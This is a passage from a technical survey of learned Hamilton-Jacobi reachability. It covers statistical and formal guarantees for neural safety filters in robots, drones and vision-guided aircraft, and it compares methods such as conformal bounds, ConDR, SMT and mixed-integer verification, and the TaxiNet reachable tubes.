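With no-go zones, the original network's policy could land the rocket safely from many states, but no threshold on the network's values separated those states from the others reliably enough. A network can therefore have a usable policy even when its values are too poor to show where that policy is safe.

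### The same bound from ranks

Conformal prediction reaches the same bound by ranking errors. Each state gets a score, such as the amount by which the network overestimates the simulated outcome. With 99 random calibration states, one new state from the same distribution, and no ties, each of the 100 states is equally likely to have the highest score. The new state's score therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding all the others and a 5 in 100 chance of exceeding the fifth-highest calibration score. The argument holds for any network and any distribution as long as the states are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability.

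The figure of 1 in 100 is an average over many calibration batches, and a single batch can leave a larger share of states uncovered. Suppose the cutoff is the $(r+1)$th-highest of $N$ scores. More than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of states score above it only if at most $r$ samples fell among the worst $\varepsilon$ of all states. The probability of that is the binomial sum above with $k=r$. For example, when the cutoff is the highest of 99 scores, about one batch in 20 leaves more than 3 percent of states uncovered.

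Scenario optimization finds the best solution that satisfies one constraint for each random sample, sometimes after discarding a few samples. Here the solution is the lowest cutoff that is at least as high as every remaining score. Discarding the $r$ highest scores gives the conformal cutoff, so the two methods agree. Lin and Bansal (2023) prove that conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimization. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, prove results in both directions. Each paper describes its connection between the two methods as the first.

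Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, explains the link intuitively. A new sample can violate the solution only if, had it been included from the start, the method would have discarded it or the solution would have depended on it. If at most $d$ samples determine the solution, the average violation rate is at most $(r+d)/(N+1)$. One sample determines a single threshold, so $d=1$.

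### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

The same samples can be used to set a threshold and certify it if the rule for choosing the threshold is fixed in advance, for instance by always allowing exactly ten failures. The binomial sum still applies, but $\varepsilon$ limits the false-safe states as a share of *all* the states in the sampled region. If only a fifth of the region counts as safe, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 percent allows up to 0.5 percent of the states counted as safe to lead to failure.

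The formula assumes that the number of allowed failures is fixed in advance, so it is a mistake to choose that number after seeing the results. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, found this mistake in Lin and Bansal's conformal proof, which sets the error rate from the observed number of failures. They repair the proof by dividing $\beta$ by $N+1$ to cover every possible number of failures. On a chaotic oscillator with 1,500 test samples, the repaired conformal bound was 2.8 percent, while the holdout method, which tests a fixed set on fresh samples, gave 2.3 percent. With 15,000 samples, the bounds were 0.84 and 0.73 percent.

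Lin and Bansal's formula remains correct for a fixed set and fresh samples, because it is then the same as the holdout bound, which allows any number of observed failures. Someone who tries 1,000 thresholds on the same samples and keeps the best should divide $\beta$ by 1,000. In the example with no failures, this raises the sample size from 13,800 to about 20,700. A final test on fresh samples avoids the correction. With $\beta = 10^{-16}$, the correction hardly matters in practice, even if $\beta$ is divided by several million.

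### Where the uncovered states can be

All these bounds limit the share of sampled states that lead to failure. They do not guarantee that any particular state is safe, and the unsafe states may lie exactly where a safety filter operates.

Suppose a car's speed is between 0 and 20 m/s, its distance from the wall is between 0 and 100 m, and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². A network labels every state correctly except for a strip 1.7 m wide along the tube's boundary at speeds between 19 and 20 m/s, which it wrongly labels safe. The strip makes up 0.1 percent of the states that the network labels safe, so the network satisfies a bound of $\varepsilon = 0.001$. But at 19.5 m/s, a filter that waits until the car reaches the learned boundary brakes 1.7 m too late, so every inattentive driver at that speed hits the wall at about 4 m/s.

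With more variables, a small share of the states can also span a wide region. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) considers uniform samples from a ball in $d$ dimensions. A smaller ball with a share $\varepsilon$ of the volume has $\varepsilon^{1/d}$ times the radius. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 3 percent of the full radius in two dimensions but 50 percent in ten. The paper also shows that a guarantee at every state requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, which a guarantee that allows a small share of exceptions avoids. For example, if a function changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, guaranteeing that it stays below 0.1 everywhere in a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1 takes on the order of $10^{10}$ samples.

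### Testing where the filter operates

One response is to take more samples near the system's current state. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) first computes a cautious safe region for the whole state space. During operation, the method places a ball at the point on that region's edge nearest to the current state and simulates from 158 random states inside the ball. If any simulation fails, it shrinks the ball to exclude the failure and tries again. The 158 samples give 99.9 percent confidence that at most 10 percent of the states in the final ball fail.

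The paper leaves a guarantee for the whole shrinking procedure to future work, but the argument used above for repeated rounds would cover a single use of it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 158 samples, each round adds a risk of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. The 10 percent limit set by $\varepsilon$ is the larger weakness. It also applies to random states in the ball, not to the states the system visits.

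In simulated races between two drones, with 12 variables in total, a drone using the method overtook safely more often than one using the alternatives. The opponent followed one known controller, so the races did not test the worst case. Each decision took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100-millisecond control step.

Testing the complete filtered system gives more relevant evidence. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) used conformal prediction to set the filter's threshold, then tested the complete system. They collected 10,000 calibration states from runs with an uncorrected filter, measured how much the network overestimated the safety of its own policy at each state, and used a high percentile of these errors as the safety margin. But the new margin makes the filter intervene earlier, so the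 system visits different states from those in the calibration set, and the original guarantee may no longer apply.

The effect appeared in a ten-variable highway overtaking task. Five networks, trained identically from different random starting weights, had failure rates between 2 and 22 percent over 50 runs each, compared with 46 percent without a filter. The network with the largest margin had the highest failure rate. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that early interventions put its policy in situations that were rare during training. A higher threshold does not guarantee a safer system if the recovery policy is poor at the new boundary.

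They therefore ran the final system again from new random starts and applied the binomial bound to complete runs. These runs reach the filter's boundary as often as real operation does, provided the starts and the task controller are the same as in real operation. Fifty runs are too few for a strong guarantee. The best network failed once, so at 95 percent confidence its true failure rate could be as high as 9 percent.

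### Adjusting the threshold during operation

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that changes the threshold while the system is running. ACoFi compares the predicted value $Q$ of each action with a new estimate one step later, which uses the next observation and the network's value there. The step counts as an error if $Q$ exceeds the new estimate by more than the current margin.

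The margin is a percentile of past overestimates. A number $\alpha_t$ sets which one, so that a share $\alpha_t$ of past overestimates lies above the margin. After each step it changes by the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the margin. Each step without an error raises it by 0.01, so the two effects balance when one step in five is an error. The filter accepts the task controller's action only if $Q$ exceeds the margin plus a small fixed threshold, with an adjustment for the discount.

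This is adaptive conformal inference, and it does not require exchangeable states. Its theorem says that after $T$ steps, the average error rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

If $\alpha_1 = 0.2$, the difference after 1,000 steps is at most 0.017. The average does not show when the errors occur, and a single error near an obstacle can cause a crash. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee.

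The method counts an error when two estimates from the same network disagree, not when the system collides. If the network wrongly assigns high values to a series of neighbouring states, its predictions can agree from one step to the next until the system fails. The method is better at detecting changes in the dynamics, such as weaker brakes, because they make the learned value fall faster than predicted.

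The test used a simulated car that navigates from overhead images, with random changes to its speed and steering that were absent from training. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, on which the learned value was below the safety threshold.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
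| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Under the training conditions, ACoFi used the safe policy about twice as often as the fixed filter, so a higher fixed threshold might have achieved a similar result. A harder navigation task gives better evidence for adapting the threshold. There, both filters used the safe policy on a little over 400 of 1,000 steps, but ACoFi had 20 to 54 low-value steps, depending on $\alpha$, compared with 140 for the fixed filter. Both filters reduced the number of goals the car reached per run from about six to about one.

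## Guarantees that hold at every state

A sampling bound allows a small region of false-safe states, which may lie where a safety filter operates. Ruling out such a region requires a guarantee about the learned function at every state, not only the sampled ones. The differential equation can provide this in principle, because a bound on the residual at every state and time also bounds the error in $V$.

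### What a vanishing loss implies

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves a convergence theorem for a version of DeepReach whose loss uses the largest residual over all states and times instead of the average. If this loss goes to zero over a sequence of networks, their outputs converge uniformly to the true $V$, meaning that the largest error over any bounded region goes to zero. An average loss does not guarantee this, as the earlier example of a false refuge behind a narrow strip showed.

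The theorem does not guarantee that training will bring the loss to zero, or give the size of the error at a given loss. A program can also find the largest residual only among the points it samples. Even so, changing the loss helped on Air3D. Hofgard took a network that had trained for about 16 hours on the average residual and trained it for five more minutes on the largest sampled residual. This noticeably reduced the maximum error.

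A larger difficulty is the assumption that $V$ is a classical solution, which has a gradient everywhere. The example of the car and the wall has such a solution, but many tubes do not. The exact solution for Air3D has a kink where turning left and turning right are equally good for the evader, although Hofgard writes that the assumption is not a concern for Air3D.

The point that has to steer around a box, from the opening section, shows what a kink does to the loss. The point moves right at unit speed and can move up or down at up to unit speed. Let $D$ be its distance from a box 4 units tall and at least 2 units long, and $y$ its height above the middle of the box. With a long enough horizon, the value in the unsafe wedge is

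$$V = -\tfrac12\,(2 - D - |y|).$$

Moving forward lowers $V$ at a rate of 0.5 and steering away from the middle raises it at the same rate, so $H = 0$. On the middle line $V$ has a kink, because steering up and steering down are equally good. A smooth network that comes close to $V$ has zero slope in $y$ somewhere near that line, and there steering contributes nothing. The residual at that point is about $-0.5$, however narrow the strip where the network rounds off the kink. The largest residual therefore cannot go to zero as the network approaches $V$, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this problem.

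### From a residual to a margin

A residual that stays above zero by a fixed amount can still give a guarantee. The argument starts from the comparison principle, which states that a subsolution never exceeds the true value function. To prove this for a smooth subsolution $W$, assume $W \le l$ and $W_t + H \ge 0$ everywhere. If the control always chooses the $u$ that attains the maximum in $H$, then $W$ never decreases along the trajectory, whatever the disturbance does. Since $l \ge W$, the margin $l$ never drops below the initial value of $W$. The best control does at least as well, so $V \ge W$.

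Now suppose a learned function $V_\theta$ satisfies $V_\theta \le l$ but violates the other inequality by up to $\delta$, so that $V_t + H \ge -\delta$ at every state and time. Lower the function by an amount that grows with the time left:

$$W = V_\theta - \delta\,(T-t).$$

The gradient does not change, and $W_t$ is larger than the time derivative of $V_\theta$ by exactly $\delta$. So $W_t + H \ge 0$, and $W$ is a subsolution. It follows that

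$$V_\theta \le V + \delta\,(T-t) \le V + \delta T$$

for a horizon that runs from time 0 to $T$. Every state in the true tube has $V \le 0$ and therefore $V_\theta \le \delta T$. Treating all states with $V_\theta \le \delta T$ as unsafe leaves no false-safe states. Givens and colleagues state the result in this form.

In the false refuge example from the section on neural networks, the vehicle approached an infinitely wide wall, and the learned function had a residual of $-1$ on one line. With a five-second horizon, the margin $\delta T$ is 5 m, which is exactly large enough on that line. Far from the line, where the learned function was already correct, the corrected tube extends 10 m from the wall when 5 m would be enough.

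Jang and Xiao point out that weaker conditions are enough if only the safe set is needed. If $W \le l$ everywhere and $W_t + H \ge 0$ wherever $W \ge 0$, a trajectory that starts where $W \ge 0$ never leaves that region. The second inequality can therefore fail inside the learned tube without affecting the guarantee.

Requiring a smooth subsolution also makes the tube too long in this example. For the point and the box, consider the subsolution's lowest value over all heights $y$ at a given distance. The slope in $y$ is zero there, so steering contributes nothing, and the inequality requires that the value not fall as the point moves straight ahead. The lowest value is negative when the point reaches the box, so it must already be negative at every distance from which the point reaches the box within the horizon. With a horizon of ten units of time, the learned tube has a tail about ten units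 long, whereas the true wedge is two units long. The tail may be thin, but every smooth subsolution has one. A maximum of several smooth functions can avoid it, because its minimum in $y$ can be at a kink, where the slope need not be zero.

### Searching for violations with a solver

Using the margin requires a value of $\delta$ that holds everywhere. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) obtained one with an SMT solver, a program that either finds numbers satisfying a formula or proves that none exist. They wrote the network and its derivatives as a formula and used the solver to search for a state and time at which the residual exceeds a chosen limit. Their solver, dReal, allows small numerical deviations, so it may return a false counterexample, but it is reliable when it reports that none exists.

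If the network's error at the end of the horizon is at most $\varepsilon_1$ and its residual is at most $\varepsilon_2$ in size, the argument above works in both directions:

$$|V_\theta - V| \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t).$$

This gives one set that contains the true tube and another that lies inside the tube. When the solver finds a counterexample, training resumes with 10 percent of the points drawn near it, and the solver runs again.

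The published test is a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the control sets, with two state variables and a one-second horizon. The task was to find the states reachable from a disc, but the equation has the same form. The network had a single hidden layer of 16 sine units. These are the results for successively tighter limits on the total error:

| Limit on the error | Solver time | Result |
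|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,367 s | Proved |
| 0.27 | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 0.27, after more training | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 0.243 | 5,537 s | Proved |
| 0.219 | 237 s | Counterexample |

Further training did not reach the last limit. The function describing the disc, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 0.5$, has a minimum of $-0.5$, so even the best proved error is about half the size of that minimum. Finding a counterexample took minutes at most, while proving there was none took up to an hour and a half. Solanki and colleagues note that larger networks make the formulas harder to check, and DeepReach's usual network has about a hundred times as many units as theirs.

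### Training toward the safe side

Another approach is to change the training so that fewer violations occur in the first place. ConDR, the method that Givens and colleagues introduced, trains DeepReach's network toward a subsolution. It writes the value function as

$$V_\theta = l - (T-t)\,\mathrm{softplus}(O_\theta),$$

where $O_\theta$ is the network's output and softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. As with ExactBC, $V_\theta$ always equals $l$ at the end of the horizon. It now also lies below $l$ at all earlier times. Only the inequality $V_t + H \ge 0$ is left to training.

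The loss aims at $V_t + H = \varepsilon$ instead of zero, with a small margin $\varepsilon$ to absorb training errors. Writing $q$ for $V_t + H$, it adds the averages of three terms:

- $\max(0,\, \varepsilon - q)$ penalizes values of $q$ that are too low, which is the dangerous side.
- $\min(|q-\varepsilon|,\; l - V_\theta)$ is zero only if $q$ equals $\varepsilon$ or $V_\theta$ touches $l$, as in the original equation.
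- $\max(0,\, q - \varepsilon)$, with a small weight, discourages values of $q$ that are higher than necessary.

With only the term for the dangerous side, and $\varepsilon = 0$, the network labelled every state of Air3D unsafe. It had no false-safe states and no violations, but with the network as its safety filter, the vehicle collided in 35 percent of runs, compared with 18 percent without a filter. The filter always overruled the pilot, using a control taken from a meaningless gradient.

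The full method avoided this collapse. The table compares it with DeepReach on Air3D and its six-variable version. Collision rates cover only starting states that the reference solution classifies as safe. They are reported against two pursuers, one that always turns toward the evader and one that follows a trained DeepReach network.

| Measure | Air3D: DeepReach | Air3D: ConDR | Six variables: DeepReach | Six variables: ConDR |
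|---|---|---|---|---|
| States where learned $V$ is at or below true $V$ | 66% | 96% | 47% | 99% |
| Unsafe states labelled safe | 0.22% | 0.09% | 1.23% | 0.06% |
| Safe states labelled unsafe | 0.59% | 0.71% | 0.32% | 0.65% |
| Collisions, simple pursuer | 4.6% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Collisions, trained pursuer | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

On Air3D, four of the five ConDR networks had no false-safe states among the tested states, and the fifth accounts for the entire 0.09 percent. In the six-variable problem, the labels were almost as accurate, but the trained pursuer still caught the evader in 7.8 percent of runs with a filter and 16 percent without one. Every run started from a safe state, so a better control would have prevented the collisions.

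A function can lie below the true $V$ everywhere and still have a gradient that points the wrong way. The collapsed network is an extreme case. Keeping the system safe requires the inequality to hold along the whole trajectory, because the inequality ensures that the chosen control stops $V_\theta$ from falling. The share of states with $V_\theta \le V$ does not measure whether the inequality holds.

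To test whether ConDR simply makes the tube larger, Givens and colleagues moved each network's threshold until it labelled at most 1 percent of unsafe states safe. ConDR then had a small advantage in volume on Air3D, where its tube filled 8.82 percent of the state space, compared with 9.00 percent for DeepReach's and 8.63 percent for the true tube. It had no advantage on the six-variable problem, where its tube filled 7.63 percent and DeepReach's filled 7.60 percent. The filters differed more on Air3D, where raising DeepReach's threshold also eliminated the collisions but made its filter intervene at least 60 percent more often than ConDR's.

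Much of the improvement comes from the softplus formula. Adding only this formula to DeepReach raised the share of Air3D states with $V_\theta \le V$ from 66 to 91 percent and cut collisions from 4.6 to 1.9 percent. Removing it from the full method raised collisions to 9 percent.

The two largest tests have no known solution, and Givens and colleagues did not verify that the starting states were safe. In the nine-variable problem with three vehicles, ConDR had collisions in 4.2 percent of runs and DeepReach in 12.6 percent. With the 13-variable quadrotor, ConDR had collisions in 5.2 percent of runs and DeepReach in 8.1 percent, but ConDR's filter was active about twice as often as DeepReach's.

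### What the ConDR theorem covers

Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation lies between $V - \varepsilon(T-t)$ and $V$. Because it never exceeds $V$, it has no false-safe states. It is also only slightly too cautious on Air3D. With their $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 and a one-second horizon, it is at most 0.02 too low, compared with a collision radius of 0.25. A trained network only approximates this solution, and ConDR's networks still violated the inequality at 1 to 3 percent of sampled points.

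To correct for these violations, Givens and colleagues drew 200,000 random states and times and used a conformal bound to find a $\delta$ that covers 99 percent of them. Raising the threshold to $\delta T$ gave a quadrotor tube that fills 7.1 percent of the state space, compared with 12.4 percent for DeepReach after a similar correction. But the comparison argument is valid only if $\delta$ holds everywhere, and the remaining 1 percent of states can contain violations of any size. The violations that caused the false refuge covered much less than 1 percent. Givens and colleagues therefore do not call the corrected tube a formal certificate.

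The margin $\varepsilon$ also protects against errors in the model. If the true dynamics change $H$ by at most $\varepsilon$, a network that satisfies $V_t + H \ge \varepsilon$ under the assumed dynamics is still a subsolution under the true ones. In tests where the pursuer was faster and the evader slower than in the filter's model, collision rates stayed roughly constant until the relative change in speed reached about $\varepsilon$, and then rose. The tube's error grew roughly in proportion to the margin.

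### One network for many obstacle layouts

ConDR learns one failure set at a time, but a warehouse robot meets a new obstacle layout every day. A network that has to cover every layout will make errors somewhere. Jang and Xiao therefore combined subsolution training with a way to make the set of possible layouts small enough to search.

Capping $l$ at a constant, 0.2 in the main test, caps $V$ at the same constant and does not change which states are safe. An obstacle can then affect $V$ only if the robot can come within 0.2 of it during the horizon. For a car with a speed of 0.6 and a horizon of one second, obstacles more than 0.8 away cannot affect $V$. The network therefore takes as input only the discs in a window around the car, in coordinates that move with the car. It accepts at most six discs. When there are more, the program replaces pairs of discs with one disc that covers both,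 which can only enlarge the tube.

The output uses almost the same softplus formula as ConDR, but the network has four such outputs and takes the largest. Training raises $V_\theta$ on average, which keeps the network from labeling every state unsafe. It also penalizes states where $V_t + H$ falls below 0.02, which limits how far $V_\theta$ can rise. The program also searches the possible windows for the worst violations and adds them to the training set. This search lowered the share of windows with a violation from 0.22 to 0.08 percent.

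Jang and Xiao also give a reason an ordinary two-sided loss is risky. For problems without a disturbance, they prove that a function with the right value at the end of the horizon and a residual of zero almost everywhere never lies below the true $V$. Any error at the kinks is therefore an overestimate, which is the dangerous direction, as with the tent in the theorem section. Trained networks need not follow this pattern, because their residuals are not zero. On Air3D, where the opponent acts as a disturbance, DeepReach's values were too low more often than too high.

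The method produced no collisions on nine types of layout within the six-disc limit, and no false-safe states beyond the tolerance of the reference grid. These layouts included rooms 6.5 times the area of those used in training. The method recovered between 96.7 and 99.9 percent of the true safe set. Each of the six competing methods had false-safe states or collisions on at least one type of layout. In more crowded scenes, merging the discs reduced the share of the safe set recovered to as little as 86 percent, and one scene contained 784 false-safe grid points. All of these points had windows outside the range used in training, which a simple check can flag.

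The one-time training took 5.2 hours, and preparing a new scene takes at most 10 milliseconds. DeepReach needs a separate network for each scene, and each takes 10 to 48 minutes to train to comparable safety.

Jang and Xiao also tested a quadrotor with ten state variables among spherical obstacles. For each method, the table gives the share of a reference safe set that it recovered, then the quadrotor's collision rate when starting from states the method labelled safe.

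| Scene | DeepReach, trained for each scene | Local windows |
|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 100%, 0.10% | 99.5%, 0.004% |
| Many obstacles | 99.7%, 0.29% | 79%, 0.16% |
| Large room | 99.8%, 13.2% | 96%, 0.025% |

The reference set contains states from which at least one of about a thousand simulated control sequences avoided every obstacle, so it may be smaller than the true safe set. Jang and Xiao found that 99.3 percent of the states DeepReach classified as safe in the large room were in the reference set. As in the six-variable pursuit game, its labels were mostly right, but its control caused collisions. Jang and Xiao claim no formal guarantee for their own method, because training encourages the inequality to hold without ensuring it, and tests check it only at sampled states.

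### Certifying a ball of states

A different kind of certificate uses only the learned controller, not the learned values. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies it to discrete-time reach-avoid problems, with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. A program simulates the controller from a state without any disturbance and records the control inputs. It then bounds how far the system could drift from this trajectory if it started at any nearby state and replayed the same inputs under any allowed disturbance.

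Suppose a difference in the state grows by at most a factor $L$ in each step, a disturbance can move the next state by at most $b$, and the starting ball has radius $r$. After $t$ steps, the drift is at most

$$L^t r + (1 + L + \dots + L^{t-1})\,b.$$

If the simulated trajectory ends more than this distance inside the target, and stays more than the corresponding distance from every obstacle along the way, every state in the ball can reach the target safely. Unlike the simulations behind the sampling bounds, this simulation does not require the worst disturbance, because the bound covers all disturbances.

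The bound can grow quickly. The two tests used 15 and 30 steps, and with $L = 1.1$ the first term multiplies the radius by about 4 over 15 steps and about 17 over 30. The bound also assumes that no controller corrects the drift, although a real one would. Li and colleagues give a second, less conservative method, which uses convex optimization to find the worst value of each constraint over a tighter set of possible trajectories. Both methods ran at about 10 checks per second.

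The tests were a 12-variable race between two drones, in which one has to overtake the other and fly through a gate, and a ten-variable highway overtaking problem. From random states in the learned safe set, 88.9 percent of drone runs and 99.2 percent of highway runs succeeded. From the certified states, every run succeeded, as the proof requires. Li and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 certified starts and report success from every one, after excluding crashes caused by low batteries or motion-capture failures. The certificate covers only the drones' motion, so anyone who relies on the drones still has to account for those crashes.

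The method is better for checking states around the current one than for mapping a whole tube. The computation needed to check one ball grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but the number of balls needed to cover a region grows exponentially. Covering a 12-dimensional cube of side 1 with balls of radius 0.1 takes more than 700 billion of them.

### Verifying the whole state region

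Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid the residual altogether. They fix a controller, divide time into steps, and require two conditions at every state in a box:

- If the network labels a state safe, that state is not in the failure set.
- If the network labels a state safe, it also labels the next state safe.

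A trajectory that starts in the labelled set stays there forever and never fails, as long as no step leaves the box. The network does not have to solve any equation accurately. Kinks in the network do not affect this guarantee, because the conditions involve no gradients.

To check the conditions, Yang and colleagues use networks of ReLU units, each of which is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and easy to check. A mixed-integer solver searches through the patterns, discarding large groups at once, until it finds a counterexample or proves there is none. The value network has two hidden layers of 32 units. For nonlinear systems, the second condition involves the value network twice and a dynamics network of the same size, for a total of about 190 units, compared with 1,536 in DeepReach's network.

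Training has three stages. The network first learns an approximate value function from the discounted equation. A fast search then looks for counterexamples among a thousand states at a time, and training removes them. When this search finds no more, the exact solver takes over, and any counterexample it finds goes back into training. Yang and colleagues had to solve three problems to make this work:

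- Exact checks were slow, so they trained nearby states to share the same on-off pattern. On a planar quadrotor, the process exceeded a two-hour limit without this change. With it, the final check took 2.9 seconds.
- The fast search got stuck at the edge of the labelled set, where most counterexamples lie. They made it turn and move along the edge.
- Removing counterexamples shrank the labelled set, in one case to nothing. They countered this by adding back states that are outside the failure set and enter the labelled set in one step.

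The method produced a verified set on all nine tasks of the paper's benchmark, Cersyve-9, using an ordinary eight-core processor. The last column shows how much of the controller's true safe set the verified set retained, as estimated from 100-step simulations.

| Task | Variables | Training after the first stage | Final check | Safe set retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
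| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 12 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Planar quadrotor | 4 | 55 s | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 83 s | 172 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 s | 48 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

The final check takes a few seconds for the robot arm, which has six variables, because the arm's dynamics are linear and the check needs no dynamics network. The number of variables therefore does not determine how long the check takes. A larger problem than checking time is that the verified set is too small. For the arm and the cart, it leaves out about 60 percent of the states from which the controller is safe, and a filter built on the set would intervene in all of those states.

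In the robot dog example, an earlier, unverified network labelled a starting state safe, but the dog's controller drove it into an obstacle from there. The verified network labelled every state on that trajectory unsafe.

The proof applies to a narrower problem than the original tube. It assumes no disturbance and does not rule out failure between time steps. Yang and colleagues also replaced all nonlinear dynamics and constraints with networks fitted to data, so that the solver could handle them. Six of the nine tasks use fitted dynamics, and the proof does not bound how far the real system departs from them. A bound on the fitting error could be added to the second condition as a disturbance, which would make the set still smaller, but they leave this to future work.

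## Computing the tube of a fixed neural network controller

Yang and colleagues verified a set of safe states for a fixed controller. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute the whole tube of such a controller, and the equation is simpler because there is no best control to find. The difficulty is now the controller itself, which may be a large network that steers by camera images, with no usable formula for how its output depends on the state.

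### What changes in the equation

Let $\pi(x)$ be the control that the network applies at state $x$. The variational inequality for the tube stays the same, but the Hamiltonian loses its maximum over $u$:

$$H = \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x, \pi(x), d).$$

Without a disturbance, $H = \nabla V \cdot f(x,\pi(x))$, which is linear in the gradient. Each state then has a single trajectory, and $V$ is the minimum value of $l$ along it.

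Suppose the car approaching the wall has a controller that always brakes at half strength, 2.5 m/s² instead of 5. The controller's value function is $V = d - v^2/5$, so at 10 m/s the car needs 20 m to stop, instead of the 10 m needed at full braking. A car 15 m from the wall at that speed is outside the best-control tube, with 5 m to spare, but under this controller it hits the wall at 5 m/s.

Fixing the controller also makes the union of the backward reachable sets exactly equal to the tube. As described earlier, the union can otherwise miss part of it. With only the disturbance left to vary, a state is in the tube if *some* disturbance leads to failure at *some* time, and it makes no difference whether the disturbance or the time is chosen first. A method can therefore compute the sets backward one step at a time and take their union.

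### An aircraft that steers by camera

Chakraborty and Bansal computed the tube of TaxiNet, a network that guides a light aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing films the runway. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple rule turns these estimates into a turn rate. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s and fails if it gets 10 m or more from the centreline.

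Nobody has a formula for the camera image at each position, but a grid solver needs the control only at the grid points. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore placed a simulated aircraft at each of the 1.03 million points of a three-variable grid, rendered the camera image in the flight simulator X-Plane, ran the network on the image and stored the resulting turn rate. They then solved the equation with the Level Set Toolbox.

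The tube was unusually large for aircraft that started 110 m along the runway, to the right of the centreline. A simulation from one of these starts showed that this was because the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied safely from the same start. It also taxied safely from there at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Elsewhere on the runway, darkness hid the real centreline and made the tube larger.

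They also computed the tube for a perfect network, which always estimates the position correctly, and found that it lay inside the actual tube. They expected this, but it isn't guaranteed. The steering rule is not the best possible control, so an error in the position estimate can help by chance, as poor visibility did near the marking.

The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, mostly to render images and run the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a trajectory from every grid state would take 67.5 days. They report about $10^5$ trajectories at 6 seconds each, but those would take only seven days. At 6 seconds each, 67.5 days is enough for about $10^6$ trajectories, roughly one per grid point. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) uses $10^6$ trajectories in a similar estimate.

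Most of the saving comes from rendering each image only once. Simulations that start from different states pass through nearly the same positions and render nearly the same images. They would be fast too if they looked up the stored turn rates instead. Random simulation can also find a single failure quickly. Finding the runway-marking failure once took 145 simulations on average, or about 15 minutes of computing. But someone has to recognize that failure among the others, and a random search does not show how far the dangerous region extends.

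In the second test, a wheeled robot with five state variables crossed an office using camera images. Its network picks the next waypoint, and a planner computes a smooth path to it. The grid had 24 million points, and the computation took 6.5 days, compared with an estimated 11,000 days of simulation. The tube exposed several kinds of failure:

- The robot clipped table corners and chair legs when it started close to them, because it could see only part of the obstacle.
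- It tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow for it.
- It drove into one particular wall. After Chakraborty and Bansal changed the wall's colour, the network chose a sensible waypoint.
- It ignored a glass door, through which it could see the floor beyond.

### One learned tube for several conditions

A tube computed on a grid covers one runway at one time of day. Chakraborty and colleagues used DeepReach to learn a tube that also depends on the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the cloud cover (clear or overcast). They rendered images at about a million random combinations of state and conditions and trained a separate network for each of five runways. Training was unstable when they tried to use one network for all five.

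The computation took about 15 hours, compared with 19 on a grid. The gap is small because most of the time goes to rendering images, which a neural solver does not speed up. Training took two hours. The learned tubes showed the same failures as the earlier grid tubes, including the one involving the runway marking, but Chakraborty and colleagues do not report an error for the learned tubes. Cloud cover made little difference because the network receives a heavily blurred version of each image.

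The tube was then used to label images automatically. An image counts as a failure if it comes from a state inside the tube, even when the network's estimate for that image is accurate. A second network was trained to recognize such images and hand control to a fallback controller. If the learned tube leaves out an unsafe state, images from that state are wrongly labeled as safe in the second network's training data.

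### Sensing error as the opponent

The TaxiNet tubes assume that the aircraft sees exactly what the simulator renders. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, drop this assumption. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, lets an opponent choose the sensing error $e$ within known bounds:

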